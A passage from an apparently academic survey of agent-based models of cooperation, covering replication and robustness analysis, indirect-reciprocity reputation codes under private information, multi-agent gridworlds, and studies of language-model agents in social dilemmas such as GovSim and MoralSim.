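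However, tolerance did matter under the original way of breaking ties. When tolerance was fixed at zero and ties went to the current agent, no agent helped in either column of the table. A likely explanation is that agents start with different tags, so none of them helps and all scores are equal. Each agent then wins the tie when it is the current agent, so no agent has two offspring and no group of identical agents forms. Some tolerance leads to the first acts of help, which make scores unequal and let a few agents multiply. Tolerance therefore seems to have been needed to start the helping in the original program, even though it wasn't what kept agents helping.

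In their abstract, Edmonds and Hales conclude that nobody can trust simulation results that others have not replicated. That may be too strong for models simple enough to check by hand, such as the three-strategy cake game, but it seems fair for a model like this one, where a single equals sign produced the main result.

### What good reporting can catch

Better descriptions would have saved these researchers a lot of guesswork. The best-known standard for describing agent-based models is the ODD (Overview, Design concepts and Details) protocol, which Volker Grimm and colleagues introduced in 2006 and have revised since. Authors who follow it first state the model's purpose, its agents and their variables, and the order in which things happen. They then explain the general ideas behind the design, such as how agents adapt and which parts of the model involve chance. Finally, they give the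 starting conditions, any input data and the rules for each process.

A careful author using this protocol would probably have specified whether agents update at the same time, how the metanorms population stays at 20 and who wins a tie. But authors can describe only the choices they notice. An author might write "The higher scorer gets an offspring" without noticing that the rule doesn't cover equal scores.

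Sharing the code fills such gaps, because the program has to do something in every case. With the code, Edmonds and Hales could have looked up how the original broke ties instead of trying several possibilities. But code can be public for years without anyone noticing a mistake in it, as with Champion's strategy, and the shared version may differ from the one that produced the published results. Researchers may also be tempted to reuse shared code instead of writing their own, in which case they inherit its errors.

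If a paper states its random seed, others can repeat a run exactly, provided they use the same code and random number generator. With a stated seed, Knight and colleagues could have checked Axelrod's ranking directly. But repeating one run does not show how unusual it was. To find that out, researchers need many runs with different seeds, and they should report the spread of the results as well as the average. Axtell and colleagues could make their comparison only because Axelrod had kept the results of 210 individual runs of his model.

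None of these practices shows whether an openly stated assumption matters. Nowak and May stated that their agents all updated at the same time, and an exact replication would have produced the same patterns. Both programs by Edmonds and Hales initially followed the published rule that agents help when the difference is no more than their tolerance, so they reproduced the rule's effect.

Galán and colleagues therefore also recommend running a model in extreme cases where the answer is already known, such as with very few agents, or solving a simplified version mathematically and comparing the results. To find artefacts, researchers can keep the core assumptions and replace the accessory ones, for example with a different selection rule or order of decisions. Edmonds and Hales discovered the importance of identical tags by changing the selection rule after they had reproduced the original results.

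## Robustness: changing the assumptions one at a time

A researcher who has reproduced a model's result still needs to know which assumptions it depends on. In robustness analysis, they change one part of the model at a time, as Edmonds and Hales did with the tags, and check whether the result persists. The method's motto comes from the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote in the 1960s that when several models with different simplifications lead to similar results, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Philosophers still disagree about whether agreement among false models is evidence of anything true.

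### Three kinds of change

Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, distinguish three kinds of robustness. Their example is a model of predators and prey by Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra:

d*x*/d*t* = α*x* − β*xy*

d*y*/d*t* = −γ*y* + δ*xy*

Here *x* is the number of prey and *y* the number of predators. Prey multiply at the rate α and predators die at the rate γ, while β and δ determine how much each meeting costs the prey and benefits the predators. The two populations balance when *x* = γ/δ and *y* = α/β. A poison that kills both species at the rate *m* lowers α by *m* and raises γ by *m*, so the balance moves to more prey and fewer predators. With α and γ at 0.4 and β and δ at 0.01, there are 40 of each. If *m* is 0.1, there are 50 prey and 30 predators. This effect is known as the Volterra principle, and it has all three kinds of robustness:

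- A result has parameter robustness if it persists when the numbers change. Researchers usually test this by rerunning a model over a range of values. Here the formulas already show that the principle holds for any *m* below α.
- A result has structural robustness if it persists when researchers remove, add or replace an assumption. The original equations give prey nowhere to hide, for example, and the principle still holds if prey can take cover.
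- A result has representational robustness if it persists in a different form of model. Weisberg and Reisman simulated individual animals instead of using equations for whole populations, and found the same effect.

Some tests described earlier fit this scheme. In the cake game, dividing the money into larger or smaller units varied a parameter, while adding visible groups changed the structure. In the dispute over cooperation on grids, updating agents one at a time also changed the structure.

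Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, note that modellers routinely vary parameters and structure, but that results which still hold under a different representation are hard to find. They also think a failed test can be more useful than a passed one, because it can reveal an overlooked assumption that the original result needed. Research on reputation contains a failure of this kind.

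### Reputation and the reasons for refusing

An agent playing tit-for-tat helps those who have helped it. In indirect reciprocity, agents help those who have a good reputation, even those they have never met. Each round, the program picks a donor and a recipient at random. The donor can give up an amount *c* to give the recipient a larger benefit *b*, or can refuse. Other agents then judge the donor as good or bad, using very small moral codes with clauses such as "refusing to help a bad person is good".

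Image scoring, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied in 1998, is the simplest such code. Helping improves a donor's reputation and refusing damages it, whoever the recipient is. Its weakness is that the reason for a refusal doesn't count. Suppose *b* is 5 and *c* is 1, and Vera refuses to help a known cheat. She saves 1 point, but she looks like a cheat and may miss out on 5 points the next time she needs help. An agent that helps everyone keeps its good reputation and earns more than Vera. Once such agents have replaced those who refuse cheats, cheats can spread because everyone else helps them.

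A code can avoid this by taking the recipient's reputation into account. Under a rule called standing, which the economist Robert Sugden described in 1986, only refusing to help a good person is wrong. In more complex codes, the verdict also depends on the donor's reputation. An observer then needs a verdict for eight situations, since the donor may be good or bad, may help or refuse, and may face a good or a bad recipient. This allows 2⁸ = 256 ways of judging. Combining these with the 16 possible rules for when to help gives 4,096 strategies.

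Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched these strategies exhaustively in 2004 and 2006. They found eight, now known as the "leading eight", that keep a population cooperating and that no other strategy can invade. All eight share five verdicts. Four of them are that anyone, whether good or bad beforehand, becomes good by helping a good person and bad by refusing one. The fifth is that a good person who refuses a bad one remains good, so Vera keeps her reputation. The other three verdicts concern other ways of treating bad people, and the eight strategies cover every combination of these.

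### How one misperception spreads

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that reputations are public. In their model, a single observer watches each interaction and tells everyone else, so all agents share the same opinion even when the observer makes a mistake. When agents watch for themselves and keep their own opinions, one mistake can make them disagree about someone's reputation.

Under the code called stern judging, it is good to help good people and refuse to help bad ones, and bad to do the opposite. Everyone starts with a good opinion of everyone.

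1. Carla helps Dev, but Alma misperceives this as a refusal. Alma now thinks Carla is bad, while Bruno and everyone else think she is good.
2. Carla needs help, and the program picks Alma as the donor. Alma refuses. By her own lights the refusal is justified, so she still thinks of herself as good.
3. Bruno sees Alma refuse someone he considers good, and concludes that Alma is bad. So does everyone else.
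4. Bruno later refuses to help Alma. The others approve, but Alma sees him refuse a good person, namely herself, and decides that he is bad.
5. Dev helps Carla. The others approve of this too, but Alma sees him help a bad person and now thinks he is bad as well.

Alma makes the only mistake, in the first step, and everyone follows the code throughout. If the quarrel continues this way, she ends up thinking everyone else is bad, and they all think she is bad.

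The disagreement can also end early if Carla gets a chance to help someone before step 2, because Alma sees her do it and thinks well of her again. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues derived the probability of each such event in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018). The following comparison applies their formulas to a population of 50 in the round after Alma's mistake.

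- Carla is the donor with probability 1/50, which ends the disagreement.
- One of the other 48 agents helps Carla with probability 48/50 × 1/49, and Alma then thinks that agent is bad.
- Alma is the donor and refuses Carla with probability 1/50 × 1/49, and everyone else then thinks Alma is bad.

The last two probabilities add up to 1/50, so under stern judging the disagreement is as likely to spread as to end. Under simple standing, another of the leading eight, helping is always good, so Alma approves of those who help Carla. Only her own refusal to help Carla can spread the disagreement, which is 49 times as likely to end as to spread.

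The two codes differ because, under stern judging, the judgment of a donor always depends on the observer's opinion of the recipient. Two observers who disagree about Carla will therefore disagree about anyone who helps or refuses her, while under simple standing they will disagree only about those who refuse.

### What private opinions did to the leading eight

Hilbe and colleagues tested all eight strategies with private opinions. The donor and the recipient always learned what the donor had done, and every other agent had a 90% chance of seeing it. Anyone who saw it had a 5% chance of mistaking help for refusal or the reverse.

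The first simulations kept the strategies fixed, in populations with 30 agents following one of the leading eight strategies, 30 who always helped and 30 who never did. After two million interactions, the opinions of agents using stern judging were no better than chance, and they considered agents who never helped good half the time. Agents using a still harsher code, called judging, thought everyone was bad.

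The researchers then let strategies compete in populations of 50, with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1. Agents mostly imitated others, preferring those with higher payoffs, and rarely switched to a random strategy. The table shows the three verdicts on which the codes differ, and how often each code was in use when competing against constant helpers and constant defectors.

| Code | Good person helps a bad one | Bad person helps a bad one | Bad person refuses a bad one | Time in use |
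|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Good | Good | Bad | 30.0% |
| L2, consistent standing | Bad | Good | Bad | 89.1% |
| L3, simple standing | Good | Good | Good | 0.5% |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good | 0.1% |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good | 0.5% |
| L6, stern judging | Bad | Bad | Good | 0.0% |
| L7, staying | Good | Bad | Bad | 24.4% |
| L8, judging | Bad | Bad | Bad | 50.0%, without cooperation |

The four codes that almost vanished are the ones under which a bad person becomes good by refusing to help another bad person. Defectors can regain a good reputation under these codes by refusing each other, which gets easier as their number grows. Simple standing is one of the four, so it almost vanished even though its followers can get over a quarrel. Judging survived half the time only because its followers never helped anyone and so did as well as defectors.

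Consistent standing did best by far, but even populations with access to it rarely cooperated more than 65% of the time. Incomplete observation was not the main cause. When everyone in a population using this code saw every interaction, cooperation still fell below 70% once the error rate exceeded 5%.

Hilbe and colleagues proved that such a population always recovers from a single disagreement, but recovery can take a long time, and new errors occur in the meantime. Under stern judging, a population of 50 agents has a 98% chance of recovering from one disagreement, but recovery takes an average of 175 rounds. In the evolutionary simulations, about 45 agents saw each action and 5% of them misperceived it, which is more than two new misperceptions per round. Nearly 400 misperceptions would therefore occur before the population had recovered from the first disagreement.

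Besides making opinions private, the researchers varied the benefit of cooperation, the error rate and the observation probability. Five of the codes never sustained much cooperation at any value they tried. The other three did best at intermediate benefits, because defectors could invade when the benefit was too low and constant helpers could invade when it was too high. Randomly assigned starting reputations made no difference in the tests with fixed strategies. But when everyone started with a bad reputation, populations using L7 never cooperated, because under this code a bad person can become good only by helping a good one, and there was no good person to help.

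### Repairs and what they assume

Several additions to the model might restore cooperation. Hilbe and colleagues suggest letting people discuss what they have seen, which may rescue codes that fail when opinions are private. They cite experimental evidence that gossip can align people's behaviour even when everyone has watched the same events. If Bruno had told Alma that Carla did help Dev, the quarrel above would have ended at once. But this solution assumes that people mostly tell the truth about each other and believe what they hear.

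Another repair replaces the two labels with a graded score. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, report that such scores can keep cooperation stable. An example shows why they might help. Suppose Alma rates people from 0 to 5 and helps anyone with at least 3. Carla has a 5, and the misperceived refusal lowers it to 4. Alma still helps her, so nobody has a reason to think badly of Alma. A persistent cheat would lose a point for each refusal and soon fall below 3. In this example, agents have to remember more than a single label, and cheats go unpunished for their first few refusals.

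Agents can also rely on their own dealings with a partner. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) describes two earlier computational studies in which agents could fake their own reputations or misrepresent those of others. Agents tended to ignore outside information when it became unreliable. The paper then develops a framework for comparing direct and indirect reciprocity mathematically. However, direct experience requires partners to meet repeatedly, so it cannot explain why people help strangers, which reputation was supposed to explain.

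Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, study punishment when agents lack some information, including under incomplete observation, where others see a donor's action only some of the time. Punishment gives agents a response to bad conduct besides withholding help, but the modeller must then specify how much it reduces the punisher's payoff and when it is justified.

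In everyday life, people would probably deal with the quarrel by considering Alma's beliefs. Bruno could excuse her for refusing Carla because she honestly thought Carla was a cheat. This would stop the quarrel at step 3, but Bruno would have to know what Alma believed, and a real cheat could claim to have made the same mistake. Judging people by their beliefs is a familiar part of morality, but none of the leading eight includes it.

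All these repairs change the explanation of cooperation as well as the model. Ohtsuki and Iwasa's result suggested that a simple code could be enough. If cooperation also needs honest gossip or repeated meetings, an explanation of how people came to cooperate has to account for those too.

### Is a robust result evidence?

Frey and Šešelja (2018), in *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, argue that researchers are not justified in treating the results of untested simulations of scientific communities as information about real science. The argument applies just as well to models of moral communities. Frey and Šešelja also deny that calling the results how-possibly explanations gives them more value. Models that passed two types of robustness analysis, however, could provide evidence for philosophical and historical hypotheses.

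In *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, Šešelja (2022) argues that an untested model gives an "epistemically opaque" explanation, meaning that one thing might cause another but nobody knows under what conditions. She describes testing a model by changing its parameters and idealising assumptions. For example, a model by Kevin Zollman suggested that scientists can do worse when they share more information. Other researchers found that this result held only for a small part of the relevant range of parameters and disappeared under some changes to the idealisations.

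By this standard, the leading eight were an opaque explanation until researchers knew how much they depended on public reputations. The tests with private opinions clarified the conditions under which they work, mostly by showing that those conditions were narrow. Zollman himself, writing with Conor Mayo-Wilson, holds that a model can show that something is possible without such validation. This seems right for bare possibility, since Ohtsuki and Iwasa showed that cooperation can rest on a code of judgement. But finding out whether it could do so in a village requires the further tests.

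Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova (2011) doubt that passing robustness tests provides evidence for a model's result. In *Buyer beware*, they argue that philosophers have greatly exaggerated the power of robustness analysis, which they consider a method of discovery, not confirmation. They have two main objections. First, researchers can replace some of a model's false assumptions but never all of them, so the result may depend on one that remains. Second, the models that researchers compare are rarely independent, since they usually come from the same framework. If ten models share a false assumption, they may agree because of that assumption and not because the result is true of the world.

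Several studies had found stern judging particularly successful at maintaining cooperation, but they all assumed public reputations. With private opinions, it was one of the worst of the eight codes. More studies with public reputations would not have revealed this problem, so the agreement among the earlier studies was weaker support than it could easily have seemed.

### Replies to the objection

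Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, reply that Odenbaugh and Alexandrova ask for too much, because a model with only true assumptions would be reality itself. They also use a weaker notion of independence. Two false assumptions are independent if researchers have no prior reason to think that both distort the result in a similar way. For example, economists can assume that transport costs rise in a straight line with distance, or that part of the cargo melts away like an iceberg. Both assumptions are false, but if industries cluster under each of them, the clustering probably doesn't depend on the exact form of the costs.

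Kuorikoski and colleagues accept that robustness analysis is useful only if the core assumptions are reasonably realistic, and that it cannot help if a whole field builds on a core that nobody questions. They partly share the worry that this second problem occurs, but do not think it occurs in economics or biology. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova also suspect that modellers select assumptions that preserve a favoured result. Kuorikoski and colleagues answer that researchers have an incentive to show that their rivals' results are fragile.

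The core of the reputation models is partly realistic. Hilbe and colleagues cite experiments in which some people seem to use complex codes based on more than the last action. But other participants always helped or never helped, so it is doubtful that a whole population shares one code.

A more recent objection is that deriving a result from a set of assumptions could not raise a perfect reasoner's confidence, because the derivation is a logical truth that such a reasoner would already know. In *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, forthcoming in the *European Journal for Philosophy of Science*, Lehtinen attributes a version of this objection to McLoone, Orzack and Sober (2025) and replies that real modellers are not perfect reasoners. When they derive a result without an assumption they had thought it needed, they should become more confident that the remaining assumptions produce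 it. This reply is convincing for simulations, since nobody would run one if they already knew how it would come out. But Lehtinen grants that the derivation only strengthens the link between the core assumptions and the result, and provides no empirical evidence that the core assumptions are true of anyone. He adds that the increase in confidence is negligible if everybody already expected the dropped assumption to be irrelevant.

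### Which changes escape the objection

Failed tests most clearly avoid Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's objection, which is to treating agreement among models as evidence. Hilbe and colleagues found disagreement. To refute the claim that the leading eight sustain cooperation however people form their opinions, it is enough to find one plausible way of forming opinions for which they don't, whether or not the models are independent. But the failure may also depend on hidden assumptions, and the repair with graded scores suggests that one of them is that everybody is simply good or bad.

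The objection also does not apply to tests that cover every possibility. Fuller and Schulz (2021) argue in *Idealizations and Partitions* that researchers can sometimes dismiss a whole group of idealisations together, if these cover the space of possibilities in the right way. Suppose a result holds for every probability of observation between 0 and 1. Each value may be false of a given village, but the true value must be somewhere in the range. The researcher has to test the middle of the range as well as the ends, because effects can reverse between them, as cooperation did when it peaked at intermediate benefits. The range also covers only villages where everybody is equally likely to see what others do. If a few gossips see nearly everything and the rest see little, the true case lies outside it.

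Experimenters could also show people the same act, record how often they disagree about the person who did it, and put that rate into the model. Odenbaugh (2013), in *Robustness Redux*, objects to this too, arguing that if the new assumption is true, the researcher could simply have used it without robustness analysis. He is right about the final model, but researchers can still compare it with the older model to learn which of the many results they obtained with public reputations they can keep.

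Changing a model's form may not test its assumption about why strategies spread. The replicator equation and the grid of neighbours look very different, but in both, strategies spread because they earn more. Hilbe and colleagues say that their results would be similar if agents inherited strategies genetically instead of imitating each other, but the number of offspring would then also depend on payoffs. Neither change addresses Levy's criticism that people may learn norms from their elders or from the majority. To test that, a modeller could have children adopt the code of whoever raised them, regardless of the payoff it had earned that person, and see which of the eight codes survive.

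## Scaling to richer worlds and more capable agents

The robustness tests described so far change only one or two of a model's assumptions. Scaling, which means carrying a result from a minimal model to more agents, a richer environment or more capable agents, changes many at once. Suppose agents with a reward for equality cooperate both in a two-player game and in a simulated world with rivers and orchards. The reward's effect has the same direction in both, but it may be much smaller in the simulated world, and the agents there may be cooperating for a different reason. Researchers therefore learn more by comparing direction, size and cause separately than by asking whether a result "scales".

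### When cooperation takes many steps

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent cooperates by choosing one move. Outside such games, cooperating usually takes many actions, such as cleaning a shared kitchen every week, and someone can be willing to cooperate but bad at it. In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind built two gridworlds to study this kind of cooperation, and called such environments sequential social dilemmas.

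In Gathering, two agents collect apples, which grow back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam at the other, and two hits temporarily remove the other from the game. Firing earns no reward, but removing the other agent leaves all the apples to the shooter. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and a capture brings more reward if both wolves are nearby.

Neither world has an action called "cooperate". Leibo and colleagues therefore trained many agents, measured how they behaved (for example, how often they fired the beam), and sorted their policies into cooperative and defecting ones. They then had these policies play each other and averaged the rewards, which gave a payoff table like the one for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers didn't have to assume the payoffs, because the simulation produced them, but they still had to decide how much firing counted as defection.

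In Gathering, agents shot at rivals more often when apples were scarce. Agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering but less in Wolfpack. The likely reason is that larger networks were better at learning the harder skill, which was hostile in Gathering (shooting a moving rival rather than picking apples) and cooperative in Wolfpack (hunting together rather than alone). A two-move game cannot show this effect because both moves are equally easy.

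### Penalties for inequality

In 2018, Edward Hughes and colleagues gave agents in two other gridworlds an aversion to inequality. They adapted a formula by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

Uᵢ = *r*ᵢ − α/(*N* − 1) Σ max(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ, 0) − β/(*N* − 1) Σ max(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, 0)

Here *r*ᵢ is the agent's own reward, *N* is the number of agents, and each sum runs over all the other agents. The α term penalizes an agent for having less than others, which resembles envy, and the β term penalizes it for having more, which resembles guilt. If two agents have rewards of 10 and 6, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the richer one gets 10 − 0.25 × 4 = 9 and the poorer one gets 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 4. Because agents in a gridworld rarely pick apples at the same instant, Hughes and colleagues compared rewards smoothed over recent time.

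In their Cleanup world, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and cleaning earns no reward. Guilt helped here because an agent lost reward when it got ahead of the others by eating while they cleaned. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and a patch picked bare never recovers. Envy helped here because agents could fine each other, and the envious ones fined those that took too much.

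In both results, an aversion to inequality increased cooperation, but for different reasons. Tennant and colleagues' equality-seeking agents, by contrast, often ended in mutual defection. One important difference is that those agents were rewarded only for equality, whereas the agents in Cleanup and Harvest also kept the reward from their own apples, so being equally rich was better for them than being equally poor.

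Hughes and colleagues also suggested that inequality aversion works partly as an aid to learning, whatever its moral significance. The damage from overharvesting comes much later than the apples, so an ordinary learner has trouble connecting the two. A penalty for inequality arrives sooner, which makes the connection easier to learn. This explanation could not apply to a single-round game, where there is no such delay.

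### Unfamiliar partners

Agents that learn together can come to depend on each other's habits. For example, two of five agents in Cleanup might always clean while the other three always eat. The group does well, but the eaters may never learn how to clean the river, which is a problem if one of them joins a group in which nobody cleans.

Melting Pot, which Leibo and colleagues released in 2021, tests agents trained in one of its worlds by placing them among background agents they have never met. The first version had more than 80 test scenarios, covering social dilemmas, reciprocity, resource sharing and other topics, and a larger version followed in 2022. The tests revealed weaknesses that were not apparent during training. Frequent cooperation among agents that trained together is therefore weak evidence that any of them has a general disposition to cooperate.

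### Moral rewards for a language model

More recent work replaces the agents as well as the world. The new agents are language models, which are neural networks trained on a very large body of human writing to continue text. Fine-tuning trains them further for a particular purpose.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, fine-tuned Gemma2-2b-it, a small language model with about two billion parameters, on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The model read a description of the game and named a move, and reinforcement learning adjusted the model according to the reward. They adapted the utilitarian and norm-following rewards from their earlier studies. The model learned moral strategies from these rewards, and moral fine-tuning could also make a model unlearn a selfish strategy. Some of the moral strategies carried over to several other two-player games.

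The direction of the earlier results therefore held in a far more complicated learner, but it is less clear how much the transfer proves. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games are too similar to show that the model generalises, and that the method shapes only the model's choices, not its reasoning. Cooperation in the Stag Hunt is also ambiguous evidence, because even a selfish agent does best there by cooperating with a cooperator. A fine-tuned model that cooperates may be following the norm against exploiting cooperators or just choosing the higher payoff. A better test would be a game in which the norm and the payoff favour different moves.

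The same reward can also lead to different behaviour in different language models. A model card hosted by FriendliAI, which has not been peer-reviewed, compares two models trained with the same recipe. Each model's reward was its rescaled game points, minus 0.75 whenever it defected on a partner who had just cooperated. The table shows how often each model cooperated after training.

| Previous round | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
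|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 100% | 94% |
| Model cooperated, partner defected | 0% | 100% |
| Model defected, partner cooperated | 100% | 100% |
| Both defected | 0% | 100% |

Gemma learned tit-for-tat, while Mistral cooperated almost unconditionally. This may be because Mistral trained against tit-for-tat. Such a partner hardly ever defects once a model cooperates steadily, so the reward does little to determine how the model would respond to a defection. That response may then depend on what each model had learned before. This is only one comparison, but it resembles the problem with the two small networks that agreed about Jack and Jill and disagreed about the paid rescuer.

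*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) extends the method to models with 8 to 27 billion parameters and adds a reward for moral reasoning. Another language model scores the agent's reasoning from 0 to 4 on four criteria, including whether the reasoning supports the action. The paper acknowledges that this judge has not been checked against human moral judgements. Rewarding reasoning partly answers *MoralReason*'s objection, but the judge's standards are much harder to inspect than a formula such as "minus 5 for defecting on a cooperator".

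Another approach is to show the model examples of the desired choices instead of rewarding it. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) does this to produce a "rational" and a "moral" agent, and compares them in trust games and in Prisoner's Dilemmas where one player moves first. The moral agent behaved almost identically in three of the four dilemmas and very differently in the fourth, where two cooperators earn 90 points in total but a defector and a cooperator together earn 100. Cooperating is less obviously the moral choice in that game, and tests that use only standard payoffs would not show how the agent handles it.

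### What a language model brings with it

A modeller who writes a tit-for-tat agent knows everything that goes into it. But a language model has been trained on text about promises, fairness and revenge, and very probably about the Prisoner's Dilemma and tit-for-tat. If it cooperates, the cause could be the payoffs, but it could also be the wording of the instructions, a memorised textbook example or the training that developers usually give it to be helpful and avoid harm. Minimal models leave out language to exclude these other causes.

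Replacing only the players in an existing game can show what difference the agents make. *An LLM-enhanced Agent-Based Model of a Sustainability Game*, by Bertolotti, Roman and colleagues, takes a game that earlier studies had run with simpler agents and uses the language model GPT-4o-mini for every player. Players build up clean industry, dirty industry and armies, and may attack their neighbours. Dirty industry and armies use up a shared natural environment, and everyone loses if it runs out.

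Bertolotti and colleagues report that their results agreed with those of the earlier studies. Without instructions on strategy, the agents could reach a balance with each other and the environment, provided they had enough information and few neighbours. But a few sentences of instruction could lead a population to fight until only one player was left, or to exhaust the environment. A general resemblance to earlier results is a weaker standard than the distributional equivalence that Axtell and colleagues aimed for, since agents can produce a similar pattern for different reasons.

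### Does greater ability lead to more cooperation?

GovSim, a simulation by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues (2024), gives language models a shared resource to manage. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If each agent catches 10 tons, the remaining 50 tons double and refill the lake by the next month, but if each catches 20, no fish remain.

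Most of the models overfished, often emptying the lake in the first month. Even the best model kept the resource going for all twelve months in no more than 54% of runs. More capable models did better, which suggests that poor reasoning about consequences was part of the problem. The agents also did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did.

By contrast, *Corrupted by Reasoning*, a 2025 study by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, cooperated less than ordinary language models. Agents could contribute to a common fund that benefited everyone equally, and could choose whether to join an institution that let members punish those who contributed little. Ordinary models overwhelmingly joined, while most reasoning models stayed out. As a result, the reasoning models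 had more free-riders and earned less, both individually and as a group.

Greater ability therefore did not consistently raise or lower cooperation, as with the larger networks in Gathering and Wolfpack. In GovSim, an agent has to think ahead to see that moderation is in its interest. In the other study, an agent that reasons about its own contribution can easily conclude that it should contribute nothing. It has to think further to see the value of an institution that would punish it for contributing nothing.

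### Payoffs against moral words

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) directly tests how much moral language matters. Its simulation, MoralSim, presents a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma or a public goods game either in neutral terms or as one of three business situations. In the first, two partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In the second, two rival companies can train their language models on data that violates users' privacy. In the third, two companies choose between a harmful and a safe way to make a household cleaner.

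The privacy situation shows how a scenario's wording matches its payoffs. The two companies compete for 100 new users. If both respect privacy, each gets 50. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 and the other gets 25. If both violate it, watchdogs notice and the number of new users falls to 60, or 30 for each company. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, but now defecting also harms people outside the game.

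The researchers combined the two games and four descriptions with two kinds of opponent, one that always cooperated and one that always defected. They ran each combination with and without a rule that eliminated agents whose payoff fell too low, making 32 set-ups, and repeated each with five random seeds. Agents had no explicit goal, could not talk to each other, and remembered the last three rounds. The morality score is the share of rounds in which the agent cooperated or, in the public goods game, the average share it contributed.

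| Model | Neutral description | Moral description | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% | 43.5 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% | 48.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% | 21.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% | 28.8 |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% | 17.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% | 7.9 |

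Moral descriptions increased cooperation in all nine language models, though the increase varied sixfold. Renaming a move from "defect" to "violate privacy" has no effect in a minimal model, so this effect comes entirely from what the language models learned in training. It was fairly stable under small changes of wording, as paraphrasing the instructions for two of the models changed the morality score by an average of only 1.8 percentage points.

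All nine models were less cooperative when they risked elimination, and less cooperative in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the public goods game. The gap between the games arose partly because agents could contribute part of their money in the public goods game. GPT-4o's score in that game fell markedly when only full contributions counted as moral.

Backmann and colleagues conclude that no model was consistently moral, but this depends on a strict standard that counts defection as immoral even against an opponent that always defects. Half of the fixed opponents always defected, so tit-for-tat would score only a little over 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched its opponent's previous move more often than any other model, so its 55.8% may partly reflect reciprocity. The standard is reasonable when defecting harms outsiders, since a rival's pollution does not excuse one's own. It is less reasonable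 for the contract, where many people would think a partner who always cheats has lost the right to honest reports. Yet most models scored highest in the contract situation and lowest in the privacy one.

The nine models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Developers have since replaced them with more capable ones, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest. The other language-model studies give no reason to assume that newer models would score higher just because they are more capable.

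### A society of hunter-gatherers

The most ambitious of these simulations returns to the question of how morality arose. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that traditional models cannot show how memory, communication and judgements of character affect moral evolution, because the agents in those models are fixed strategies in an abstract game. Their own agents, which use the language model GPT-5-mini, gather plants, hunt animals, talk, share food, rob, fight and have children in a simulated prehistoric society.

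Each agent has health points, which it loses over time and through injuries, and it dies when they run out. Hunting brings more food than gathering but is dangerous, and works better in groups. Every run starts with eight agents, two of each moral type:

- Universal agents care about everybody.
- Reciprocal agents care about those who show similar concern for others.
- Kin-focused agents care about their relatives.
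- Selfish agents care only about themselves, and have children but do not look after them.

Children always inherit their parents' type. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members after 80 steps. More than one type can survive in the same run.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
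| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation drives survival and that selection strongly disfavours selfishness in every setting. The totals over all 20 runs broadly support this: universal agents survived 12 times, reciprocal agents 10, kin-focused agents 8 and selfish agents 4. The individual settings support it less well. In the baseline, selfish agents survived as often as reciprocal ones, and in two other settings they survived once while kin-focused agents never did.

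The paper also argues that judging others takes effort, so universal agents, which help without judging, do best when judging is hardest. The results with hidden types are consistent with this, since universal agents survived in all four runs, while reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones. The discussion also cites the setting with less communication, but there reciprocal agents survived in three runs and universal agents in two. With four runs per setting, a difference of one run could easily be due to chance.

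Misjudgements also harmed conditional cooperation in the previous section's models of private reputations. Unconditional helpers could allow defectors to spread in those models, but in Zhou and colleagues' simulations, selfish agents died out in every run with hidden types. Zhou and colleagues report that the selfish agents' aggression soon revealed their type. When food was scarce, some selfish agents killed each other because they expected no help from other selfish agents and saw them as dangerous rivals. Agents with a fixed strategy could not have developed this behaviour on their own, so the richer model is useful for suggesting mechanisms that a modeller might not have considered.

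The cause of the moral behaviour is harder to identify, because each agent's instructions describe its moral type and the agent checks its plan against that type before acting. Zhou and colleagues therefore attribute individual behaviour to following instructions and treat only the changes in the population as emergent. Another language model, GPT-5, correctly identified the agents' types from their behaviour about 89% of the time.

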